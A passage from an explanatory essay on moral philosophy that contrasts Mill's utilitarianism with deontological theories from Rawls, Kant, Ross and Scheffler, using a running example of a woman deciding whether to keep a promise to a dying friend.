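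She could also argue that Mill is only describing how people ordinarily use the word "wrong". He does write "we do not call anything wrong", and he is looking for what distinguishes justice from other parts of morality, not announcing a new theory. This reply is better, but Mill gives no sign that he rejects the ordinary usage, and he needs the distinction between duty and expediency to answer Comte. Brink himself finds the passage hard to reconcile with the act utilitarianism he sees in the second chapter.

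The texts fit together best if Mill is answering different questions in the two chapters. In the second chapter and the letter to Venn, he is mainly asking which acts are better, and he judges them by their effects on happiness. In the fifth he asks which acts we may demand from people, which he settles by considering what we should punish. Anna's funfair could then be the better act by 100 units and still be wrong, because it breaks a rule worth enforcing. A difficulty for this reading is that Mill also describes utility in the second chapter as the test of right and wrong, and does not warn the reader that "wrong" will later mean something narrower.

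It also leaves Anna with two answers. If she knows that her case is the exception and the funfair would make people happier, she should build it, because Mill says in *A System of Logic* that happiness ought to be "the controller" of all our ends. But he also wanted people's feelings about their promises to be too strong to disappear whenever breaking one would make people happier. Someone with the upbringing he recommends would probably build the reading room without calculating which option was better.

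## How utilitarian and deontological theories differ

On some readings of Mill, Anna should build the reading room even though the funfair would make people happier. Most deontologists would agree, so the verdict on her case doesn't distinguish the two kinds of theory. Deontologists also care about consequences, so that doesn't distinguish them either. A deontologist who thinks Anna must keep her promise still has to consider whether the builder she hires will run off with the money. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) remarks that every ethical doctrine worth our attention takes consequences into account, and that one which did not "would simply be irrational, crazy".

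### The good and the right

Rawls instead classifies theories by how they connect the good (what is worth having or bringing about) with the right (what we ought to do). A teleological theory defines the good without referring to the right, then defines the right as whatever produces the most good. Utilitarianism is the standard example. A deontological theory is any theory that is not teleological, either because it denies that the right act is always the one that produces the most good or because it needs some idea of what is right to work out what is good. Reidy (2014), in *Deontological vs. teleological theories*, traces this definition to William Frankena and notes that Rawls's own theory of justice is deontological in both ways.

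Hedonists can easily define the good independently of the right, because we can recognise and compare pleasures without asking whether anyone has behaved well. A theory could also count a fair distribution of pleasure as a good and require us to maximise both. Rawls would not call this theory teleological in the classical sense, because we can't recognise a fair distribution without some idea of what people ought to get.

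This difference can affect a decision. Suppose 450 of the funfair's 1,000 units come from the pleasure some visitors take in knowing that Catholics can't come in, and Anna has already subtracted the Catholics' disappointment. Mill might think this a poor sort of pleasure, but he has to count it. On Rawls's view, people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty have no claim to that enjoyment. Rawls doesn't decide what is just by adding up satisfactions, but leaving this pleasure out of the sum would reduce the funfair's total to 550 units, less than the reading room's 600.

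Rawls's definition classifies some of Mill's interpreters oddly because it applies the requirement to maximise to acts as well as institutions. A sanction utilitarian thinks that the act with the best results can be wrong if it breaks a rule worth enforcing, so the definition makes her a deontologist, even though she justifies everything by its effect on happiness. It seems better to classify a theory by its ultimate reasons. The theory is utilitarian if Anna should keep her promise only because people are happier when they enforce such promises, and deontological if the promise gives her a reason that does not depend on any such benefit.

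### Constraints, permissions and duties to particular people

Deontologists usually accept constraints, which are bans on certain kinds of act that hold even when the act would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the familiar example of a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. An act utilitarian would have to approve of killing the healthy patient if it had no other effects, but most people are horrified by the idea. Yet most people also think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. One explanation is that the surgeon uses the healthy patient's body to save the others, whereas the bystander would save the five even if the second track were empty.

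Some constraints are absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, cite the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists allow a constraint to give way when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling reserve "constraint" for restrictions that do not arise from a special relationship, which would leave out Anna's duty to her friend. We can use the word more broadly, because the ban on breaking promises also holds when breaking one would do more good.

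Many deontologists also allow people to do less good than they could. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, defends a permission to give one's own projects more weight than an impartial sum would give them. Suppose Anna had made no promise and the legacy were hers to keep. Spending it on herself would bring her 250 units of happiness, against the funfair's 1,000. If she may count her own happiness five times, her 250 units become 1,250 and she may keep the money, but if she may count it only three times, they become 750 and she may not. Even in the first case, she would do nothing wrong by building the funfair.

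Deontologists also believe in duties to particular people. A utilitarian can agree that parents should usually look after their own children first, since they know them best. But suppose a father could get two other fathers to care for their children by neglecting his own. If all that matters is the total amount of parental care, he should neglect his child. Most people think his child has a claim on him that the other two children lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such duties explain who is entitled to complain when they are broken. If Anna builds the funfair, the would-be readers may be disappointed, but she has broken her word only to her friend.

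### One broken promise to prevent two

Suppose two of Anna's neighbours, Ben and Clara, have made similar promises to dying friends and are about to break them by investing in a funfair of their own. If Anna opens hers first, theirs will no longer be profitable and they will keep their promises. The three promises are equally serious, and nothing else that matters morally depends on what she does. If each broken promise reduces happiness by 300 units, an act utilitarian will say that Anna should break hers, since that loses 300 units instead of 600. If there is a constraint against breaking promises, she must keep hers and let Ben and Clara break theirs.

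Thinking that broken promises are extremely bad does not produce the constraint, because even if each breach reduced happiness by a million units, one breach would still be better than two. Someone who cared only about minimizing broken promises, and not about happiness, would also tell Anna to break hers.

Scheffler finds this puzzling and asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" The puzzle rests on what he calls maximising rationality, the idea that if you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. Utilitarians share this idea with egoists, who rely on it when they pursue their own advantage, and with anyone who takes the faster of two trains. Deontologists seem to agree that it would be better if nobody broke promises, but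 they forbid Anna to do what would leave the fewest promises broken.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot tried to remove the puzzle by questioning the idea of a better outcome. She argued that a benevolent person wants good outcomes, but justice limits what she may do to get them, and once justice forbids an act it makes no sense to ask whether its outcome would be better. Scheffler replies that we do understand the question. People facing a hard choice often say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, whether or not they are utilitarians. We can also state the puzzle without mentioning outcomes, by comparing one breach with two.

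Deontologists could instead deny that morality aims to reduce the number of breaches. On this view, morality gives each person the separate goal of keeping her own promises. Scheffler thinks this makes the duty itself hard to explain. If it doesn't matter morally whether people break their promises, why should Ben keep his when breaking it would suit him?

He also sees it as possible that constraints have some justification besides the badness of the acts they forbid, or that there is more to rationality than maximising. In an earlier book, he had argued that the permission to favour one's own projects gives proper weight to an important fact about people, but he could not find a comparable argument for constraints.

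In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) looks for the further justification in the relation between the agent and the people she would wrong. This is plausible in Anna's case. Her friend relied on her, and the other two friends relied on Ben and Clara. If she broke her word, she would sacrifice her own friend's claim to make Ben and Clara more reliable. The American philosopher Frances Kamm appeals instead to the status of the people a constraint protects. If we were allowed to wrong one person whenever this prevented two similar wrongs, everyone would have a weaker kind of protection, even if fewer people were wronged.

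Others deny that wrongs to different people add up, since nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that harms would then not add up either, so five deaths would be no worse than one and the bystander would have no reason to divert the trolley. Few deontologists want to accept that. Steuwer's and Kamm's answers are more attractive, and they explain why Anna's own promise matters specially to her. It is harder to explain why her friend's claim should win over two other people's equally strong claims.

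### Kant's two formulas

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that all duties follow from a single principle, the categorical imperative, which applies to us whatever we happen to want. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), states it in several ways. In the formula of universal law, we must act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. To apply the formula:

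1. State the maxim, including its purpose.
2. Imagine that everyone acts on it, as if it were a law of nature.
3. Ask whether you can will that world while acting on the maxim yourself.

Kant's example is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, though he knows he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises. The man can't will a world in which everyone makes false promises and also expect to get money by making one.

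Anna's case is different, because she meant her promise when she made it. Her maxim is roughly "If I have promised a dying friend to spend money in one way, and can secretly please more people by spending it in another, I will do that." If everyone acted on this, dying people would presumably stop trusting such promises. If Anna's friend gave her the money because of her promise, her plan would defeat itself, since she would never have received the money. But if the money was hers all along, she could still build a funfair even if nobody trusted deathbed promises. We might reply that in such a world she would have no promise to break. So whether her plan defeats itself depends on exactly what we take her to be doing.

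In his formula of humanity, Kant tells us to treat every person, including ourselves, always as an end and never merely as a means. We may still use other people's services. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker knows this and agrees to it. The lender in Kant's example can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the borrower hides it from him.

This formula gives a clearer answer for Anna. If her friend entrusted her with the money for a reading room, building a funfair uses that trust for a purpose the friend never agreed to. It's less obvious how Anna could mistreat someone who has died, though the friend was alive when they made the agreement. Kant also thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, but it is a wider duty that leaves us some choice about when and how. On the usual reading, it does not override a strict duty such as keeping one's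 word, so Anna's generosity has to come from money that nobody else has a claim on.

### Did Kant rely on consequences?

In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill praises Kant's system as a landmark in the history of philosophy. But he says that when Kant tries to derive actual duties from his principle, he "fails, almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction in all rational beings adopting the most immoral rules. According to Mill, Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting them. If Mill is right, Kant's test is a kind of rule utilitarianism.

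Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, objects that this leaves Kant's word "contradiction" without a meaning. We could give it one by defining rational people as opposed to bad consequences. But Kant wants to prove that a fully rational person would be moral, and his argument would be circular if he built concern for everyone's good into the idea of rationality.

Some of Kant's defenders have looked for the logical contradiction that Mill couldn't find. They argue that if everyone made false promises, promising would die out, so we would have to imagine people making promises in a world without promises. Korsgaard agrees that this argument works for promises, because they depend on a shared practice that too many violations can destroy. It does not work for violence. If every mother kept awake by her baby's crying killed the baby, the result would be terrible, but killing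 would still be possible.

Other defenders, such as H. J. Paton, appeal to the purposes that actions have in a well-ordered system of nature. On this view, promises exist to create trust, and false promises frustrate that purpose. Korsgaard replies that the liar need not care about that purpose. If he is happy to live in a world without trust, he can give up both the purpose and the practice of promising.

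In her own view, the contradiction lies in the agent's purpose. The borrower wants money and chooses to get it by making a false promise. But he must also will a world in which false promises no longer get anyone money, so he wills an end while willing that his means to it fail. Kant had already argued that anyone who wills an end must, if rational, also will the necessary means within his power. The borrower therefore contradicts himself, whether or not he cares about anyone else.

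Kant's test and Mill's version of it would give different results if people were happier without loans, perhaps because so many borrowers ruin themselves. Mill's version would then give no objection to everyone's making false promises, since the consequences would be welcome. But the borrower would still fail Kant's test, because he wants a loan and could not get one if everyone made false promises. Mill is right that we have to predict what would happen if everyone lied, but wrong that the test is whether we would like the result. As Korsgaard explains, Kant's test picks out acts that work only because most other people don't do them, and so it detects cheating and unfairness.

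Mill's charge has more force against Kant's argument for helping others. Kant imagines a prosperous man who decides neither to harm nor to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, but says the man can't will such a world, because he may one day need help and would have deprived himself "of all hope of the aid he desires". That sounds very much like a consequence nobody would choose. A Kantian can answer that anyone who has purposes must also want the help those purposes may require, so the argument is still about what the man wills and not about the general happiness. But a rich and stubborn man might accept the risk of going without help.

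Mill makes a related complaint in his fifth chapter. He says that all rational beings could adopt a rule of utter selfishness, so Kant's principle has meaning only if we take it to require rules that everyone could adopt "with benefit to their collective interest". But Kant had more or less granted that everyone could adopt a selfish rule when he admitted that people could live without helping one another. He denied only that anyone could *will* such a world. Mill overlooks this because he restates Kant's principle as a question about which rules everyone could adopt, leaving out what the agent can will.

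### Ross's list

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that both Kant and the utilitarians had oversimplified morality by looking for a single principle. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several basic duties:

- *Fidelity:* keeping our promises and telling the truth.
- *Reparation:* making up for wrongs we have done.
- *Gratitude:* returning what others have done for us.
- *Justice:* preventing people from getting happiness, or missing it, contrary to what they deserve.
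- *Beneficence:* making other people's lives better.
- *Self-improvement:* becoming wiser or more virtuous.
- *Non-maleficence:* not harming others.

Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each is a real moral reason that settles what we should do unless a conflicting duty is stronger in the circumstances. Ross agreed with Mill that we have a duty to make people happier, but he thought that utilitarians had mistaken one duty for the whole of morality.

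Anna's duty of fidelity favours the reading room. Her duty of beneficence favours the funfair, which would produce 400 more units of happiness. If her friend had once helped her through a difficult time, gratitude would be another reason for the reading room. Ross considers a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. He denies that we should break it, and thinks only a much larger difference would justify doing so. He doesn't give a figure, so we can't be certain what he would say about 1,000 against 600, though he would probably tell Anna to keep her word. If the money could buy medicine for fifty dying children, he would surely tell her to break it.

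Ross also considers whether promises matter only because breaking them damages trust. Suppose two men are dying alone together, and one has promised to do something for the other before they die. Nobody else will ever know whether he did it, so breaking the promise can't make people trust promises less. Ross thinks the man obviously still has a duty to keep his word. This case resembles Anna's secret, except that Anna will live on and breaking her promise might affect her character.

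Ross's theory also explains why Anna shouldn't break her own promise in order to stop Ben and Clara from breaking theirs. The duty of fidelity is a duty to keep one's own promises. Preventing other people's breaches is at most a way of benefiting someone, and two such benefits don't obviously outweigh her promise. Ross could change his verdict if she could prevent a hundred breaches, but someone who believes in an absolute constraint could not.

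### Mill's account of rights

Mill knew that many readers would consider justice the best argument against his theory, because a person's rights seem to hold whatever the general happiness requires. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he surveys what people call unjust, such as taking someone's property, giving people less than they deserve or breaking faith with them. In every case he finds both a wrong and "some assignable person who is wronged". Charity differs because, although we ought to give to the poor, no particular poor person has a right to our money. So Mill, like the deontologists, believes in duties to particular people.

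Mill says that to have a right is to have a valid claim on society to protect your possession of something, by law or by education and opinion. A man who earns £300 a year in fair competition has a right to compete, but not to the £300, because society need not guarantee his success. But if he owns £10,000 of government stock at 3 per cent, he has a right to £300 a year, because society has agreed to pay it.

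Mill says he can give "no other reason than general utility" for why society should protect such claims. But he thinks the utility involved is of a special kind, because rights protect our security. We can do without most good things, or replace them, but not security, since nothing would be worth much beyond the present moment if anyone stronger could take it away. The claim gets its emotional force from the desire to hit back at people who hurt us, which sympathy extends to those who hurt others. Mill believes these feelings become so strong that a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, and rights come to seem absolute.

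Mill's explanation supports the deontologists' verdict on Anna. If she builds the funfair, she has broken faith with a particular person. Mill calls the disappointment of expectations the main wrong in breaking a promise, and says that few hurts are greater than being let down by someone we fully relied on. But Anna's friend has died and will never be disappointed, so Mill has to say that society should protect promises to the dying because living people need to be able to count on them. Kant locates the wrong in how Anna treats her friend and Ross in the fact that she gave her word, while Mill makes it depend on the security of other people.

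The difference matters when protecting a right would benefit nobody. On Mill's account, the dying man in Ross's example would have a right only if a general practice of enforcing such promises did some good. We could defend the practice because most promises don't involve someone about to die alone. If we judge only the single case, the man would have no right to protect, even though the promise is the same.

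Mill also allows rights to be overridden. He says that to save a life, it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to help. In such cases we usually say that what is ordinarily just is not just here, which spares us from saying that an injustice can be praiseworthy. Ross could also approve of the kidnapping, but he would explain it differently. On his view, the doctor's claim would still exist even though a stronger duty outweighed it, and the kidnapper should feel some regret and try to make it up to him. Mill could also recommend compensating the doctor, but only because this would do some good.

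Rawls objects that utilitarians can treat our belief in the priority of justice only as "a socially useful illusion". Mill would deny that it is an illusion. He calls justice the most sacred and binding part of morality, and he thinks its importance to human happiness fully explains why. But he makes rights depend on the facts in a way that Rawls does not. They could agree that slavery was unjust even when most people in slave-owning countries thought it useful, because Mill could say those people were wrong about its effects. They would disagree only if slavery really had produced more happiness than any alternative. Mill would then have no further objection to it, while Rawls would say that other people's gains can't justify taking away the slaves' freedom. Mill might reply that slavery would never produce the most happiness, and he may well be right, but Rawls's objection does not depend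 on that.

### Restating deontology as a theory about outcomes

Some philosophers doubt that the contrast is as deep as it looks. Suppose we rank outcomes from Anna's point of view, and count her breaking one promise herself as worse than other people breaking two. She would then produce the best outcome in her ranking by keeping her promise and letting Ben and Clara break theirs. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that we can restate ordinary moral theories in this way. Douglas Portmore developed the idea in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). On his method, the agent should rank an act's outcome using everything the theory treats as relevant to whether the act is right. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" the theory.

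The ranking has to differ from person to person, so that Anna ranks the outcome in which she breaks her promise as worse and Ben the one in which he breaks his. Adding broken promises to a common list of bad things wouldn't be enough, because Anna would then have to keep their total number as low as possible. The ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose Anna could avoid breaking two promises next year by breaking one today. If the constraint also forbids this, she must now rank today's breach as worse than two of her own later ones.

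Portmore aims partly to keep what is attractive in both kinds of theory. It is hard to believe that bringing about the best outcome could ever be wrong, or that the surgeon should kill his patient. We can reject both claims if the surgeon ranks outcomes in which he commits murder low enough.

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that not every moral theory fits this form. He derives three requirements from the idea that consequentialists maximise the good. Everyone must share the same ranking, some available act must always be right, and verdicts across different choices must be consistent enough to come from a single ranking.

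Dreier and Portmore give up the shared ranking, and Brown would say that this means giving up consequentialism too. Even if each person can have a separate ranking, the other two requirements exclude some theories. Suppose a theory contains two absolute duties, and someone has made conflicting promises. Under that theory, whatever he does is wrong. But if he has only a few options, at least one must come top of any ranking, so a theory that requires him to choose the best option will always permit at least one.

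Consistency between choices is a less obvious problem. Suppose you may keep £100 or give it to a charity that will cure one person. Since both are permissible, they must be tied for best. Now suppose a second charity could cure two people for the same £100. Many people would say that you may still keep your money, but that if you give it away, it would be wrong to cure only one person. Keeping the money must now rank above curing one person, although the two were tied before, so no single ranking gives both results.

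A defender of Dreier and Portmore could say that curing one person when you could have cured two is a different outcome from curing one when you could not have cured two. If outcomes are described this finely, a ranking can reproduce the verdicts after all. But this makes the restatement less informative, because each outcome's description now includes what else the agent could have done.

Scheffler's puzzle remains even where the restatement works. We can still ask why Anna should rank one breach of her own as worse than two by other people, and a deontologist will presumably answer that she owes her friend something. That duty explains the ranking, so the theory still relies on an idea of what is right to decide which outcomes are good, which makes it deontological by Rawls's definition.

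The restatement does show that "produce the best outcome" is too loose to distinguish Mill from his opponents. If outcomes can be ranked in any way, the phrase rules out hardly any moral view, just as "happiness" rules out very little if it covers whatever anyone wants. Mill makes the much narrower claim that only happiness is good in itself, and that Anna, Ben and Clara should all count it in the same way, whoever has it. Ross rejects the first part, and anyone who believes that Anna must keep her promise while two others break theirs rejects the second.

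## Whether deontological principles are more precise

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill reports that many of his contemporaries trusted justice over utility because they thought utility was "an uncertain standard, which every different person interprets differently", whereas nobody could mistake what justice commands. He replies that people argue just as fiercely about justice, and that even one person's idea of justice contains several rules, which sometimes conflict.

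### Punishment, wages and taxes

People who disagree about punishment all appeal to justice. Some think we may punish a criminal only for his own good, because it is unjust to sacrifice one person for others' benefit without his consent. Others think it is despotic to punish adults for their own good, but that society may punish them in self-defence. The reformer Robert Owen thought all punishment unjust, because a criminal's upbringing and circumstances formed his character, and nobody should suffer for what he cannot help. Mill accepts the rule behind each view, and says that each side seems to win until it has to consider the other two rules.

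Some philosophers tried to justify punishment by imagining that the members of society had once agreed to be punished if they broke the law, on the principle that nobody is wronged by what he consents to. Mill answers that the agreement is a fiction, and that even courts do not follow this principle consistently, because they cancel agreements that rest on fraud. People who accept punishment also disagree about how much is just. Some want an eye for an eye, some want the penalty to match the criminal's guilt, and some want only enough to deter him and others from repeating the crime.

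Mill's second example is a co-operative business that has to decide whether skilled members should earn more. One side argues that everyone who does his best deserves the same pay, and that talented people already enjoy more admiration and influence. The other side argues that a skilled worker produces more, so equal pay amounts to robbing him. Mill thinks neither side can refute the other, because one is asking what the worker should receive and the other what the community should give.

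A state that needs £100 in tax from two people who earn £100 and £900 a year could charge them £10 and £90, in proportion to their incomes. It could take a higher percentage from the richer one, perhaps charging them £2 and £98. Or it could charge them £50 each, as a club charges all its members the same subscription. Mill says nobody supports the equal charge, because it seems inhumane and harmful, but he considers its principle as sound as the others. After all, we think it fair when a shopkeeper charges rich and poor the same price.

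Mill concludes that "social utility alone can decide" the question about wages and that only utilitarians can resolve the confusion about taxes.

### Does utility settle these disputes?

We can test this on the co-operative. Assume again that a person's happiness is the square root of his income in pounds. If a skilled and an unskilled worker produce £800 between them and share it equally, each gets £400, and their total happiness is 20 + 20 = 40. Suppose they instead pay the skilled worker £576. If this encourages him to work hard enough that they produce £900, the other worker gets £324 and the total is 24 + 18 = 42, so the higher wage is justified. If they produce only £801, the other worker gets £225 and the total is 24 + 15 = 39, so the higher wage is not justified.

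This is some progress, because the two workers can now try the higher wage for a year and see what happens to production. But they also need to know how much happiness each gets from money, which is much harder to find out.

Utilitarians have disagreed about taxes too. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill supported exempting a basic minimum income from tax but opposed taxing larger incomes at a higher rate, because he thought it would penalise work and saving. Edgeworth, who also wanted the greatest total happiness, later argued that in principle the state should take from the richest first, since they would miss the money least. He expected practical difficulties to limit how far a government could apply this principle.

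Mill remarks that people's ideas of what equality requires always follow their ideas of what is useful. They call differences of rank unjust if they think them harmful, but not if they think society needs them. If he is right, disagreements about utility are a cause of disagreements about justice, so appealing to utility is unlikely to end disagreements about justice. The advantage of appealing to utility is that it shows people what evidence to look for.

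A principle other than utility could also resolve the conflict between rules of justice. Rawls would allow some people to earn more only if this also benefited the worst off. He meant this rule for the main institutions of a society, but the co-operative could adopt it. The co-operative would then reject the higher wage even when production rises to £900, because the unskilled worker's pay would fall from £400 to £324. Rawls's rule may be mistaken, but it is at least as definite as Mill's.

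### Two descriptions of Anna's act

Kant offered a single test that was supposed to prevent such disputes. Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, objected that the test is useless until we know which descriptions of an act are relevant. In her view, Kant was so strict about lying that he never considered whether the circumstances of a lie might belong in its description.

Anna could describe her plan to build the funfair in two ways:

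- "I will secretly break a promise to a dying friend when I can please more people by doing so."
- "I will spend a legacy on whatever will please the most people."

If everyone acted on the first principle, her plan would defeat itself, at least if she received the money because of her promise. If everyone acted on the second, legacies would please a great many people, and she could still achieve her purpose. Both principles accurately describe her act, but it fails Kant's test under the first and passes under the second.

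A Kantian can reply that Anna must test the principle she is really acting on, not whichever true description suits her. She knows about the promise and relies on nobody else knowing, so an honest statement of her plan has to include it. The same requirement rules out narrow maxims, such as one that applies only to people called Anna who inherit money on a Tuesday. But if she has stopped thinking about the promise and sincerely sees herself as giving the town a treat, the Kantian would have to say that she ought to have included the promise in her maxim. Kant's test cannot establish this, because we need the maxim before we can apply the test.

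Anscombe makes the same objection to Mill. She points out that almost any act can be described so that it falls under several of his secondary principles. Building the funfair is both a broken promise and a good use of money meant for the public. This is a serious problem for the rule reading of Mill and the rule-based sanction reading. It is a much smaller problem for the act reading, because the funfair gives its visitors 1,000 units of pleasure however we describe it.

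### Ross's duties have no fixed order

Ross counts both descriptions. Anna's act is *prima facie* wrong because it breaks a promise and *prima facie* right because it benefits 500 people. His difficulty is how to combine them, since he does not offer the definite order of precedence among moral principles that Mill had asked for. If he ranked keeping promises above helping others in every case, the man who had promised to return a book by noon would have to leave the child in the canal.

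Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, replies that utilitarians cannot fairly criticise deontology for imprecision. Those who value both knowledge and pleasure have no principle for weighing one against the other and must rely on opinion. Those who value only pleasure must still trace an endless variety of effects, so he calls their claim to have a readily applicable test "quite illusory".

This is a fair reply about what people can work out in practice, but the theories still differ. If Anna knew and could measure every effect of both options, a hedonist could tell her exactly how to compare them. Ross admits that even someone who knew all the advantages and disadvantages of an act would have no principle for deducing whether it was right.

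Ross does not think this makes the answer arbitrary. In the same chapter, *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, he compares judging an act to judging a poem. We may find some of a poem's qualities beautiful and others not, but we do not deduce its overall beauty from a list of them, and we can still judge it well or badly. He adds that nobody knows for certain what will be to his own advantage in the long run, yet people who think about it usually do better than people who act on a whim. He expects reflection to help in the same way with duty.

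David McNaughton argues in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross's theory has more structure than critics allow. Ross thinks some duties are weightier by nature, though a lighter duty can sometimes override a weightier one. For example, the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them, which is why we may not steal from one person to give to another.

Ross also explains some rules by more basic ones, which helps to mark their limits. He thinks lying is usually wrong because it harms people and because anyone who joins a conversation implicitly promises to be truthful. McNaughton considers a parent who lies to her children in the card game Cheat, where lying is part of the game. She harms nobody and has made no such promise, so her lie isn't even slightly wrong. Ross's explanation therefore gives us a reason to exclude such lies from the rule. But it does not settle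 how much weight Anna's promise has, and two people who accept everything Ross says could still disagree about whether 400 extra units are enough to release her from it.

### How much must be at stake?

The same question is more troubling when the act is a killing. *Deontology at the Threshold*, by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, examines the view that we may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but may do so once the number we can save reaches a high enough threshold.

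In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless he murders someone. If they have one hostage, most deontologists would tell him to refuse. If they have 400, those who reject absolute bans would say he may commit the murder. So the murder seems to become permissible at some number in between. But nobody can explain why that number should be 57 and not 56, and it is hard to believe that the difference between right and wrong is arbitrary.

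The usual answer is that the boundary is vague, like the one between red and orange. Ellis replies that this does not help, because even a vague boundary has to be somewhere, and we need a reason to put it roughly between 50 and 60 rather than between 7 and 20. Widespread agreement about which things are red settles where the colour boundary lies, but it cannot settle a moral question, because we must be able to ask whether everyone in our society is wrong. Ellis also calls appeals to judgement "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless there is something for the judgement to be about.

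He contrasts the threshold with a speed limit. If someone drives too fast along an empty road to get a heart patient to hospital, we can roughly assess the excuse, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver was trying to save one. A deontologist cannot compare the two sides this way, since she thinks murder is wrong regardless of any further aim the ban serves.

Ellis's argument is strong, but it may set too high a standard. Ross says he would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. He would presumably not miss it to give a stranger a moment's amusement. We have no common unit for promises and accidents, and no exact point at which the appointment gives way, but it would be a mistake to put that point at a moment's amusement. Our judgements therefore seem not to be arbitrary, even without a shared aim. But this only excludes the extremes, and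 does not answer Ellis's challenge about why the threshold for murder should be nearer 50 than 20.

Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina have also tried to make thresholds exact by proposing mathematical functions for them. In 2011 Christopher Wonnell questioned this approach because our moral judgements can change abruptly and following a rule is not supposed to feel like doing a sum. Another difficulty is that a formula can be precise even though we have no reason to prefer its numbers to slightly different ones. Suppose Anna may break her promise only for a gain of more than 300 units plus a sixth of what the reading room is worth. She then needs a gain of more than 400, and the funfair's gain falls just short. If the formula used 299 instead of 300, the funfair's gain would be just large enough.

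An act utilitarian does have a reason for his threshold. If nothing else is affected, he may kill one person to save two equally happy ones, because two such lives contain more happiness than one. Most people think this threshold is far too low, so even an exact threshold with a clear reason behind it can seem wrong. Mill loses some of this exactness when he distinguishes pleasures by quality, because he must then rely on the opinions of his judges, much as Ross relies on considered judgement.

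### Unclear boundaries and unclear quantities

Deontologists can avoid thresholds by making some bans absolute. Such a ban is easy to apply in most cases, since a person can usually tell whether she is about to murder someone without estimating anybody's happiness. But it covers little. In a manuscript quoted in *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019), Anscombe says that a morality made up only of bans on "fairly definitely described actions" would leave us free to do anything else. If I may not lie, I could still tell the truth, change the subject, make a joke or say nothing, and the ban does not help me choose. Mill's principle at least applies to all of these options.

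Anna's case shows that different uncertainties matter to each kind of theory. If she has overestimated the visitors' pleasure and each would get only 1 unit, the funfair's total falls to 500 and the reading room becomes the better option on the act reading. This does not affect a deontologist who thinks that she must keep her promise, because that conclusion does not depend on the figure. Suppose instead that Anna's promise was unclear. Her feverish friend murmured, "You'll build it, won't you?", and Anna squeezed her hand. A deontologist has to decide whether that was a promise, but an act utilitarian can leave the question open because the answer hardly changes what either option would do for the town.

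Pleasure, which Mill's principle tells us to promote, is also usually harder to define than a promise. Anscombe thought this difficulty was a fatal objection to Mill and Bentham "from the very outset". She noted that Aristotle had struggled to explain how pleasure could be both the same as the activity we enjoy and different from it. "Fatal" is too strong, since people often know which of two afternoons they enjoyed more. But disputes about what counts as a promise seldom involve such a basic conceptual problem.

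Even if everyone accepted Anna's figures and agreed that she had promised, Mill's readers would still disagree about whether breaking the promise was wrong, because they connect happiness with duty in different ways. Deontologists do not need this connection, since they think a promise creates a duty by itself, but they disagree about how strong that duty is.

Mill can give Anna the same plain rule about promises, as a secondary principle, and it would usually be just as easy for her to follow. But he justifies the rule by its effect on happiness, so if she cannot estimate that effect, she has less reason to be sure the rule is good.

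## What the vagueness costs and what precision would cost

Anna's duty has changed several times, even though her totals have stayed the same. The table changes the answer to one open question at a time. It leaves out the chance of rain and any loss of trust from the broken promise unless a row mentions them.

| Reading | What Anna should build | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rightness in proportion to happiness | Both are right, the funfair more so | A shift of more than 400 units |
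| Only the best act is right | The funfair; the reading room is wrong | A shift of more than 400 units |
| Acts are only better or worse | The funfair is better, but nothing is required | A shift of more than 400 units |
| Best expected result, even chance of rain | The funfair, by 25 units | A chance of rain above about 53 per cent |
| Best actual result | The funfair if it stays dry, the reading room if it rains | The weather |
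| Quality as a weight | The reading room, if poetry counts for more than about 1.67 times as much | A lower weight, or more visitors |
| Absolute priority for higher pleasures | The reading room | Nothing, while one reader enjoys it |
| Happiness as getting what one wants | Either | Whether the wishes to see the promise kept are worth more than 400 units |
| Happiness as using higher capacities | Probably the reading room | Evidence that few people would read seriously |
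| Act reading, counting lost trust | The funfair, if the breach costs less than 400 units | A higher chance of discovery |
| Rule reading | The reading room | A useful exception that people could apply reliably |
| Rule-based sanction reading | The reading room, even if the funfair would do more good | Blame so painful that the rule is not worth enforcing |
| Act-based sanction reading | The funfair is wrong only if blaming Anna would do the most good | The effects of her guilt |

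Whether rightness comes in degrees affects only how we rate the reading room, since the funfair is ahead in all of the first three rows. The choice between total and average happiness makes no difference, because the same people will exist whatever Anna builds. But the open questions about the quality of pleasures, the nature of happiness and the link between happiness and duty can each change what she should do.

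Combining three views on quality, three views on which consequences count and four views on how happiness determines duty already gives 36 readings of the principle.

### Where the readings agree

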